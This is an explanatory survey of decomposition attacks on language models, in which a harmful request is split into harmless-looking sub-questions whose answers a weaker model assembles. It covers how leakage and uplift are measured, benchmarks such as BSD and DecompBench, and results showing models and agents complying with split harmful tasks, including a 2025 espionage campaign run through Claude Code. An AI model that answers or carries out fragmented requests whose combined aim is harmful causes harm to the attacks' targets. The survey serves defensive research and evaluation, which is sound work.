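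In laboratory work, someone with a correct written procedure may still fail because they have never handled the equipment, can't tell when a step has gone wrong, or don't know which details matter. Text may not be able to teach them those things. This is a good reason to doubt that a decomposition attack would let a beginner make something dangerous, but it applies equally to a complete answer given in a single reply. If a written procedure is not much use to a beginner, refusing to write it doesn't protect much against beginners, whether or not they could assemble it from parts. Decomposition attacks are a greater concern when the attacker already has the laboratory skills and lacks only the written knowledge.

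Attackers also have to know how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and thought the risk would need to be judged case by case. They noted that the user may not need this knowledge if the model's outputs are instructions to another program, such as one that sends email, because that program may combine harmless instructions into a harmful action by itself.

### Recognising the aim by reasoning

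A model that reasons well might work out what a set of questions is for without being told, just as a person at the firm's front desk who heard both of the employee's questions might well guess what she was doing. This objection deserves more attention than the others because, if it is right, the problem will shrink as models improve.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, a February paper that they later retitled *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had a model break each one into fragments. They then put the fragments into one context (all the text a model has in front of it when it writes a reply) and asked the protected model to use them to describe the complete procedure. That final instruction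 was the same every time and did not mention the harmful aim.

The versions differed in how much the model had to infer. In the simplest, it had to join two fragments. In another, it had to follow three fragments in order, each referring to the one before. The hardest had four fragments and left out an idea that connected them. For example, if the secret were the location of the firm's office, two fragments might mention a sea wall and harbour fees, and the model would have to infer that the office was on the coast before it could use the facts about trains. For comparison, the researchers also tried each harmful request in its original wording.

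They varied the length of the context too. Some tests contained only the fragments and the instruction. In others, the researchers scattered the fragments through the text of old books, up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments, in total. Another model then scored each response from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of responses that scored below 5, the score for full compliance with the harmful request. These are the averages across the models:

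| How the request appeared | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments to join | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments in sequence | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The models almost never complied fully with a harmful request they could read directly, even in the middle of a long book. When they had to infer the request, they complied nearly half the time in short contexts and more than half the time in long ones. If anything, the table overstates their safety, because a response could include prohibited content and still score only 4.

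Models that reasoned better were not reliably safer. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mathematics score on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but its safety ratio on fragmented requests averaged only 35% in short contexts. GPT-oss-20b, a much smaller model with the second-lowest mathematics score, averaged 89%. GPT-5.2 did well on both measures, with a safety ratio of 85%, and held up better than most in long contexts. The differences between developers suggest that safety training matters more here than general ability, although the study did not compare training methods across these models.

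Fu and colleagues tested whether the models complied because they had failed to work out what the fragments meant. They wrote harmless requests on similar subjects, split them up in the same way and checked whether three of the models could reconstruct them. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed all of the harmless four-fragment requests at 64,000 tokens, but its safety ratio on the harmful requests was 40%. Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless requests in every condition, yet its safety ratio fell to 2% in two of the long-context tests. These models could evidently infer an unstated aim but often failed to apply their rules to what they had inferred.

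The objection is stronger when the same model reasons for longer. Users of GPT-oss-120b can set how much it reasons before it replies. With fragments in a 64,000-token context, its safety ratio was 12% at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the added text, the ratio rose from 72% at low effort to 92% at high, with almost all of the gain between low and medium.

The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests why. In contexts of 16,000 tokens at low effort, the model combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful in 73% of its responses. At high effort this fell to 13%, and in another 10% of responses the model gave a warning but complied anyway. Its reasoning at high effort was about twelve times as long as at low effort.

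Safety training can also help, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained for safety. The better one raised the safety ratio on fragmented requests from 34% to 82%. It also refused 41% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, compared with under 2% for the original model. A provider would have trouble selling a model that refused so many ordinary requests.

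Research on escalating conversations supports the same conclusion. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, ran three kinds of multi-turn jailbreak against two OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 84.7% against o4-mini, even though only o4-mini is a reasoning model. The researchers then trained a small reasoning model on 2,177 conversations in which people had marked the harmful intent turn by turn. It read the whole conversation and warned the protected model when it detected a harmful aim. Attack success fell to 40.7% against GPT-4.1 and 58.0% against o4-mini. Without that training, the same small model barely helped. One of the three attacks still succeeded at least 86% of the time, so the method is far from a complete defence even for jailbreaks.

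The objection is therefore partly right. Models can learn to recognise an unstated aim, and they do it better when they think for longer or are trained specifically for it. But getting better at mathematics doesn't automatically make them better at this. The newest models that Fu and colleagues tested came out in late 2025, and later ones may well have improved.

### When the parts never share a context

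Even a model that passed all of these tests could miss a decomposition attack. Fu and colleagues put every fragment of a request into one context, and Kuo and colleagues trained a monitor that could read the whole conversation. But the employee asked her two questions in separate conversations. When the assistant received the question about trains, it had no record of the question about the coast, so it could not connect them.

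The parts of an attack can also contain less evidence of its aim than the fragments in these experiments did. Fu and colleagues had another model check 300 sets of fragments. It found that no fragment stated the full harmful request, but 161 sets included at least one fragment with some sign of danger. The tested models often failed to detect the aim despite such signs. In a decomposition attack that meets Sun's conditions, each request should be permissible by itself, and innocent users send the same requests.

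Suppose 1,000 people a year ask the firm's assistant whether the new site has a rail link, and two of them are trying to identify the town. From that question alone, even a perfect reasoner can conclude only that the person asking has a 0.2% chance of being one of the two, so it is sensible to answer. More careful reasoning might make the assistant surer of that figure, but wouldn't give it a reason to refuse.

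Now suppose that only 20 people ask about both the railway and the coast, including the two who are after the secret. There is then a 10% chance that someone who asks both questions is after the secret, which might justify asking what the information is for or referring the matter to staff. The assistant can make this estimate only if something links the two questions to the same person. Even then, the provider needs a model that can recognise the person's aim, and the results from Fu and colleagues show that this is hard by itself.

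Progress in reasoning also helps attackers, because the assembling model combines the answers entirely by reasoning. If freely available models get better at reasoning, an attacker will need less expertise to turn permitted answers into a restricted one, while the protected model will still receive one question at a time.

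## How leaked information and added capability are measured

Most safety tests measure an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a forbidden output. The tester runs a set of attacks on a model and checks each reply against a policy. The employee's two questions about the new office would not count as successful attacks, because neither reply named the town.

To measure a decomposition attack, the tester has to compare what the attacker knows or can do after the attack with what they knew or could do before it. Counting the reply about the rail link as forbidden would not help, since innocent staff get the same reply.

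Some researchers keep the name "attack success rate" but count something else. Sun and colleagues use it for the share of protected tasks for which the attacker receives every necessary piece. The same model could therefore have accurate attack success rates of 0% in a jailbreak test and 100% in a decomposition test.

### Impermissible information leakage

Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how an attacker's knowledge changed. They took the questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection that stands in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They recorded the probability that the assembling model gave to each answer option before the attack, and again afterward, when the model also had its notes on the protected model's replies. They treated the probability of the correct option as the attacker's belief in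 the restricted answer.

Checking only whether the model chose the right option each time would miss smaller changes. After the reply about the coast, the employee can't decide between Saltmere and Gullhaven. If she guesses Gullhaven both before and after the reply, she is wrong both times, even though the probability she gives to Saltmere, the right answer, has doubled.

Taking the logarithm of the final belief divided by the initial belief would register that change. But suppose one attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and another's from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, so both attackers get the same score of 2.20. The first now almost certainly knows the answer, while the second still gives it less than a 1% chance. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief:

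leakage = final belief × ln(final belief / initial belief).

The first attacker now scores 0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98 nats, and the second scores 0.009 × 2.20 = 0.02 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The formula gives the inferential adversary's score for a question with only one restricted answer.

For the four towns, it gives these results:

| What the employee has learned | Belief in Saltmere | ln(final / initial belief) | Leakage (nats) |
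|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The site is on the coast | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| It also has a rail link | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The two replies together leak four times as much as the first one alone, although each halves the number of possible towns. If she had asked about trains first, that reply would have leaked 0.35 nats and the reply about the coast would have added 1.04. The amount a reply adds therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. A provider that measured each reply separately, starting from a belief of 0.25 both times, would add 0.35 and 0.35 and get half the true figure.

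Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, also includes beliefs in harmless answers. For each reply, it sums the same expression over every possible answer, then averages these sums over the replies the model might give. After the reply about the coast, Saltmere and Gullhaven each contribute 0.35 nats, so the sum is 0.69. If a wrong reply about the trains then made the employee certain of Gullhaven, the sum would be 1.39 nats, the same as if she had learned the truth, but the leakage would be 0. Glukhov and colleagues also average the leakage over possible replies when they use it to set a limit for defences.

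The weighting makes averages harder to interpret. An attacker who initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 can score at most 1.39 nats, but one who gives it only 0.01 can score 4.6, so a few questions of the second kind can raise the average a lot. The score can also be slightly negative. If a misleading reply lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.10, the leakage is −0.09 nats, but if the probability falls to zero, the leakage is 0. It is therefore useful to also report how often the attacker chose the right answer.

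The probability a model assigns to an option is also only a rough measure of belief. It can change with the order or wording of the options, and the model can be very overconfident.

The multiple-choice format also helps the attacker, because a list of possible answers is itself information. The employee knew the four towns, so she could pick questions that would distinguish between them. Without the list, she would first have had to work out which towns were plausible.

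### Misuse uplift

A simpler measure is the number of extra tasks that the attacker can complete. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift as:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

Both rates refer to the same set of harmful tasks. The employee would name the right town 25% of the time by guessing and 100% of the time after reading both replies, so the assistant gives her an uplift of 75 percentage points. If she had already seen the plans, the uplift would be zero.

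Uplift is easier to interpret than a figure in nats, but it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the weak model can complete the tasks alone, no attack can produce uplift. If the protected model answers them when asked directly, the attack has no safeguard to bypass.

Brown and colleagues found both problems in existing collections. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a common jailbreak test, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. On WMDP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions. When a model did not refuse a WMDP question, splitting the question up gave worse results than asking it directly.

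This is a fair criticism of the leakage experiments, which also used WMDP. Glukhov and colleagues partly avoided the problem because their attacks had to get past the Llama Guard 3 filter. But someone using either of those Claude models could probably have asked the question directly.

Brown and colleagues therefore require three things of a test question:

- Weak models that don't refuse harmful requests do no better on it than guessing.
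- Strong models with safeguards refuse it.
- A strong model that doesn't refuse can answer it.

The last requirement excludes impossible questions, on which an attack would fail no matter how poor the safeguards were. All three requirements apply to the question as a whole. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Brown and colleagues don't require the protected model to allow each sub-question, so an attack in their tests can include sub-questions that the model refuses.

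### How 4,800 candidates became 50 questions

Few questions meet all three requirements. Brown and colleagues built a procedure for finding them, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions from WMDP and asked it to rewrite them as more harmful ones on the same topics. They then removed candidates in three steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes the candidates | 4,800 |
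| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The weak models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, which anyone can download. The last filter removed about 96% of the remaining questions, which means the weak models could often answer questions that Claude had refused, though the wording of the options may have made some of them easy to guess.

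The 50 questions are all about biology, and the same procedure produced another 15 about cybersecurity. An appendix to the paper gives a different count of biology candidates, in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These rounds yielded 57 questions, and the researchers removed the seven most similar to others. On either count, about 1% of the candidates or fewer were kept.

To check that the questions were hard because they require ability in biology, Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse. They combined the models' scores on several biology tests into one measure of ability and compared it with the scores on the new questions. The two ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the biology questions in WMDP, the correlation was only 0.11.

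This is good evidence that stronger models do better on the new questions, but it doesn't prove that the official answers are correct. No biologist set the answers. An answer counted as true if three strong models agreed on it, and one of the three, GPT-4.1, had also written the question. Models that learned from similar text may share mistakes. If they do, other strong models will probably give the same wrong answer and score well, so the correlation would not reveal the error. An attacker could then be counted as successful for obtaining a false belief from the protected model, which Glukhov's formula was meant to exclude.

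With only 50 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, if the questions are treated as a sample of all those that might have qualified. A difference of a few points between two attacks is therefore weak evidence of which would work better on other questions. Brown and colleagues release the questions only under controlled access, which is sensible for harmful material but makes the official answers harder for others to check.

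### What the uplift is relative to

The size of the uplift depends on both the attacker's model and the protected one. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with the stronger Qwen3-235B, the new model answered 73% of the biology questions alone and 73% with GPT-5's help, so the uplift was zero. With the six sub-questions per task that this test used, the stronger attacker had less to gain from GPT-5, which was itself no safer than before.

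Refusals can also lower a model's starting score and inflate the measured uplift. Llama-3.1-405B answered 34% of the questions alone and 71% with GPT-5's help, but it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. Part of the 37-point gain therefore reflects refusals rather than missing knowledge. An attacker with a version that never refused would start from a higher score and gain less.

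Part of an uplift could also come from splitting the question, since models often do better when they work in steps. Brown and colleagues checked this by having Qwen2.5-7B answer its own sub-questions without a strong model. It got 28% to 33% of the original questions right, depending on the number of sub-questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Splitting therefore helped a little at most, so a much larger uplift must come mainly from the protected model's answers.

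### How many questions an attack needs

An uplift figure gives the result of an attack but not the number of questions it took. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, connect that number to the information in each reply. They write I for the mutual information, in bits, between one reply and the thing the attacker wants to find out, and ε for the error rate that the attacker will accept. Their lower bound on the number of queries N is:

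N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

If each reply carries 0.1 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 66 queries. Doubling the information per reply to 0.2 bits halves that to about 33. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of queries.

However, the formula isn't a strict minimum in every case. Each of the employee's questions splits the remaining towns in half, so each reply carries 1 bit. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of seven questions, but she needed only two and made no error. A sounder minimum comes from an earlier step in the derivation, where N replies carry at most N times the information of the most informative one. Identifying one of four equally likely towns with certainty takes 2 bits, and a yes-or-no reply carries at most 1, so she needed at least two questions.

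The formula is more useful as a rule for how attacks scale when replies are noisy and the attacker has to accumulate evidence. Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models with three kinds of attack, which tried to extract a model's hidden instructions, jailbreak it, or recover text that the researchers had made it unlearn. When an attack adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries it needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information in each reply. Attacks that only paraphrased the same request repeatedly didn't follow the rule.

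An attack took far fewer queries when the attacker could see more of the model's output. It took about a thousand when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the model's numerical scores for possible words, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full written reasoning.

None of these was a decomposition attack, so the numbers don't apply to decomposition attacks. For example, the attacks that Glukhov and colleagues ran typically took six exchanges. Kaneko and Baldwin also counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply, which tests for a forbidden output. But their work shows why a limit on the number of questions means little without an estimate of what each answer reveals.

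### Testing the assembled result

When the restricted result is a program, the tester can run it. Sun and colleagues did this with tasks of two to six components each. The 91 tasks in their main experiments have 2,190 tests in all, so a component that only looks right is unlikely to pass.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. An attack has abstract success when the protected service has released an answer to every necessary request. It has realised success only if every answer works and the assembled program passes the final test. The employee would have abstract success once she had both replies, and realised success once she correctly read "Saltmere" off her map.

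They use abstract success in their theory and main comparisons so that a defence gets no credit for the protected model's programming mistakes. This is reasonable for comparing defences, but it can overstate what attackers would obtain. The overstatement could be large for unscreened tasks, since nearly half of Sun's candidate tasks had a valid plan but never led to a working program.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) also tests the combined result. It gives a coding agent three separate work tickets, then checks whether the resulting code contains an exploitable flaw. Kothamasu and colleagues similarly test agents that do other kinds of work by checking the final state of files and databases.

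When testers can't run the result, they often have another model judge it. Brown and colleagues point out that GPT-4 judged the results when Jones and colleagues tested attacks that produced Python scripts. A model can judge thousands of long answers at little cost, but it may give a high score to a confidently worded answer that contains a wrong step. This is a particular risk with decomposition attacks, because the weak model that writes the final answer may combine correct parts incorrectly and still produce fluent text. The judge also needs enough knowledge of the subject to detect such errors.

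Running the result avoids this problem, but this works much better for software than for biology or chemistry, where a full test might mean making something dangerous. Tests in those fields therefore rely on multiple-choice questions or judges, even though a wrong score there could matter most.

### From test scores to real harm

None of these methods measures actual harm. A correct answer to a biology question is one piece of knowledge, and the 50 questions count equally even if some answers would be far more useful to an attacker. The programs written for Sun and colleagues ran only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real victim. An uplift of 40 percentage points on such tests doesn't mean that a real attack is 40 points more likely to succeed.

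The weak model is also a doubtful substitute for a person. Brown and colleagues call models without refusals cheap but imperfect stand-ins for non-experts. A small model may know more facts than a beginner but be worse at noticing when facts conflict. A person can also search the web, ask a colleague or try something out. As in the leakage experiments, some of the measured gain may therefore be information a search engine could have supplied. But someone with practical experience might use the protected model's answers better than Qwen2.5-7B does, so the test could also understate the risk.

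Success rates on a fixed set of questions also leave out time. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who has an unrestricted copy of the provider's own model but can run it at only about one word fragment per second, while the provider runs it at 100 per second. Both copies would score the same on a test without a time limit, so the measured uplift would be zero. But access to the faster copy could still help greatly with a task that requires days of planning and trial and error.

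Experiments with people can address some of these gaps by comparing how well one group does with access to a model and another does with only the web. These trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model and defence, and trials of the most dangerous tasks would have to stop before anyone produced the harmful result.

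## What experiments and documented misuse show

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues tested whether a decomposition attack gets more information from a protected model than a jailbreak does. The jailbreak was PAIR, in which the attacker's model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until the protected model answers it. Both attacks used the same small assembling models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and could make only a limited number of requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered every input and output. The table gives the average leakage in nats, with standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two attacks were equally effective.

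| Assembling model and subject | Decomposition | PAIR jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

If an attacker starts out 25% confident in the right answer, a leakage of 0.95 would raise that confidence to about 81%, and a leakage of 0.43 to about 55%. These figures are only a rough guide because the averages mix questions with different starting levels of confidence.

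Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, but the largest gap is not the best supported. A common correction for making four comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0125, and only the two Llama results meet that threshold. The chemistry gap with Mistral could easily be due to chance.

The filter also flagged decomposition less often than PAIR. With Mistral, it raised an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack in biology and 0.30 in chemistry, compared with 1.15 and 2.07 for PAIR. With Llama, the averages were 0.03 and 0.11 for decomposition, and 0.13 and 0.58 for PAIR. An average of 0.34 flags means that at least 66% of those attacks raised no flag, so a provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would have missed most of them.

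Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR scores lower because it has to find one prompt that looks harmless and also gets a clear answer to a forbidden question, and these goals conflict. A decomposition attack can instead learn a little from every reply.

### Strict models and lenient ones

Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with four jailbreaks on their own 50 biology questions, which test safeguards better than the WMDP questions in the 2024 experiment. Qwen2.5-7B was the assembling model, and each attack could call the protected model up to twelve times per question. They also tested a version of decomposition in which the assembling model had extra training on harmless questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

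| Protected model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Decomposition, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

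Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored far below that when asked directly because refusals counted as wrong answers. The best jailbreak got 18.7% from GPT-5, which is also worse than guessing. Decomposition got 45% to 51%, or about 23 to 25 of the 50 questions.

A lucky choice of 50 questions could explain the gap between the two versions of decomposition, but the gap between decomposition and guessing is too large for that. Qwen2.5-7B scored around 30% with its own answers to the sub-questions, so about 15 to 20 points of the score came from GPT-5's answers.

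For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the jailbreaks did better. Refusals help explain the difference between the two models. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the sub-questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42.0%. Gemini got 64.7% of the questions right without any attack, so it must have answered at least that many, which left fewer refusals for splitting to get round. Splitting also has the drawback that Qwen2.5-7B has to work out the final answer from the pieces, whereas a jailbroken Gemini gives the answer itself.

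Decomposition was not the better attack overall, beating the best jailbreak by more than two questions only on o3 and GPT-5. Brown and colleagues also count Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a success for their trained version, but in their own table a jailbreak is ahead by less than one question, effectively a tie. Comparing decomposition with the best of four jailbreaks slightly favours the jailbreaks, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which would work.

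GPT-5 still refused more than half of the sub-questions. The attack could do well anyway because multiple-choice questions can be answered with partial information, but that wouldn't be enough for a program that needs every component. If the protected model had an independent 48% chance of answering each of four necessary requests, the attacker would get all four answers only about 5% of the time.

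Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the attacker's and also free to download, answered 68% of the questions on its own. An attacker would therefore have scored higher by switching to the larger model than by using the small one to question GPT-5. Questioning GPT-5 raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 10 percentage points, while questioning Gemini 2.5 raised it by 20. Qwen3-235B gained 12 points from Gemini and nothing from GPT-5. GPT-5's refusals therefore seem to have reduced what a capable attacker could gain, although they did not prevent the attack by a weak one.

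The uplift was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing cybersecurity questions less often, so an attack could add less.

### Combining models

The results above depend on a weak model turning permitted answers into a restricted one. In 2024, Jones and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a frontier model writes a secure program and a weaker model adds a flaw. They used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw.

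Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases when it wrote the flawed program in one go and in 3% when it wrote a secure program first and then edited it, so splitting the task did little without the stronger model.

The size of the gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B never exceeded 4% with any partner. A permitted answer is little use to a model that can't make the small change needed to misuse it. Relying on GPT-4's judgement is a weakness, since no security specialist checked the flaws, but GPT-4 would have to be very unreliable for its errors alone to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

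In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave a set of hard cybersecurity challenges to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. It solved none of them alone, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% when it directed several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which had the full context. Part of the increase may come from the software that coordinated the agents, because the solo attempts used a simpler set-up. Real providers may also allow exercises like these, which the researchers classed as forbidden only for the experiment. The result is therefore better evidence that a weak model can direct stronger ones than that the stronger ones would have refused the whole task.

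### Agents that change files and databases

Kothamasu and colleagues published their 253 agent tasks as DecompBench at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. DecompBench tests whether an agent that refuses a harmful task will carry it out when it is split into smaller tasks. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft and financial crime. They tested seven agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B.

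Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%, where completing a task means that the final result passed every check. When the same tasks arrived as separate subtasks, these agents refused some part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of them and completed 42.7% to 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%. After the split, it refused 1.8% and completed 32.0%.

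The Qwen result shows that splitting a task not only avoids refusals but also makes the model more likely to complete it. Among the tasks it did not refuse, Qwen completed about a third of the split ones, compared with about a fifth of the whole ones. Short, separate instructions are easier to carry out, which is also why they help with ordinary work.

Refusals also account for only a minority of the failed attacks. Depending on the agent, between 67.9% and 97.2% of the incomplete split tasks failed without a refusal, usually because the agent couldn't operate one of the services correctly. This is weak protection, since developers are working to make agents better at operating such services.

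The newest models were less useful to the attacker than some older, smaller ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of these attempts and attributed the failures to overthinking. This explanation is tentative, and they ran the larger models only once each, although three runs of the smaller ones had shown little variation.

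DecompBench also doesn't fully measure misuse uplift. The weak model that failed every whole task was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, but the tasks were split up by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker could get the agents to do with a planner as good as GPT-4o, but an attacker with only the small Llama model might not be able to do the same.

The scoring is fairly reliable by comparison. Three-quarters of the checks use fixed rules, such as testing whether a database row exists. GPT-4o helped judge the rest, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150. Almost half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, so the overall rates are less informative about other kinds of harm.

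### Do stronger models leak more?

A stronger model knows more and explains it better, which should make its answers to permitted questions more useful to an attacker. But it may also be better at noticing what the questions are for. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from biological weapons to cheating in exams.

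A version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusal behaviour turned each aim into five neutrally worded questions. Each of eight protected models answered the questions separately, and the Qwen model then combined that model's answers into one result. Only the protected model varied, so differences between the results came mainly from it. Four other models compared the results in pairs and chose the one that gave more practical help towards the aim. A result won if at least three of the four chose it.

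In both model families the researchers tested, the larger models could be more useful to the attacker than the smaller ones, even though the larger models tended to refuse more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, outright refusals rose from 1.9% of questions for the smallest model to 5.4% for the largest.

Of the 24,000 answers, 89.7% contained no refusal, 7.2% were partial refusals and 3.2% were outright refusals. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often, at 11.1%, and Liao and colleagues think this is why it did relatively poorly in the pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of partial refusals, at 19.2%, but it refused outright only 1.8% of the time, and its answers were still among the more useful ones.

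A partial refusal can leak as much as an ordinary answer. Suppose the employee asks the firm's assistant whether the new office has a rail link, and it replies that it can't discuss the location but that staff who come by train won't need the shuttle bus. This reply still tells her that there is a rail link, so a test that counted it as a refusal would overstate the assistant's safety.

However, the judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 81% of the aims, but coin tosses would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time. All four agreed on only 20.5% of the aims. A standard measure of agreement, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 for this pair. It was higher for most other pairs but never exceeded 0.43.

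Liao and colleagues also had four models separately score each result from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.98 with GPT-5.2's answers and 0.85 with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Such a small model seems unlikely to have supplied nearly as much dangerous knowledge as GPT-5.2. The scores may be close because many of the aims need no rare knowledge, because the judges are too generous, or because the assembling model, which is more than twenty times as large as Qwen3-0.6B, contributed its own knowledge. It was instructed to use only the answers it received, but the experiment has no comparison without those answers. The study therefore ranks protected models against one another but doesn't show how much any of them added.

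The researchers also offer a mathematical reason to expect more leakage from better models. Let R be the probability that a model's answers can be assembled into something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that had matched its training data perfectly. For k sub-questions, they prove that:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2).

Here Δ measures, in nats, how much worse the real model is than the ideal one at predicting a whole answer. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*. If R* is high because the training data contains the pieces of a dangerous procedure, a good enough model will leak them.

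The formula gives an upper limit on the gap, so it doesn't prove that risk rises with every improvement. It is also informative only when the model is very close to ideal. With five sub-questions and a Δ of 0.4, the right-hand side is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. That Δ is an error of only 0.008 nats per fragment in an answer of 50 word fragments.

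A small experiment supports the idea that instructions can be assembled from separate facts. Liao and colleagues broke 100 everyday WikiHow instructions into individual facts and added only the facts to the training text of very small models. The wider models assigned a higher probability to the original instructions, which had never appeared whole in their training. This is indirect evidence about an attacker who combines answers afterwards, because here a single model combined the facts during training.

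The results from DecompBench and the 600 aims differ on the effect of model strength, but they measure different things. Liao and colleagues compared written answers, where more knowledge helps directly. Kothamasu and colleagues required an agent to complete a sequence of actions, and a more knowledgeable model can still make a mistake at one step. Neither result supports a general rule that the newest model is the most dangerous to question.

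### Documented cases

This research repeatedly cites three cases from 2025 as real decomposition attacks. In each case, it matters whether the model gave the person anything they couldn't have got elsewhere.

The clearest documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the summary by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. Software outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. This kept the overall plan away from the model, as in the experiments with agents. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

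Security professionals do this sort of work every day with ordinary tools, so Claude probably gave the attackers labour and speed more than secret knowledge. That can still be serious, because it could let a group attack thirty organisations with the staff it would normally need for three.

Anthropic's report describes banning the accounts involved but, as Brown and colleagues note, does not specify how the attackers divided their activity between identities. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers split up tasks and that a provider can connect sessions, but weaker evidence about attacks spread over many unrelated accounts.

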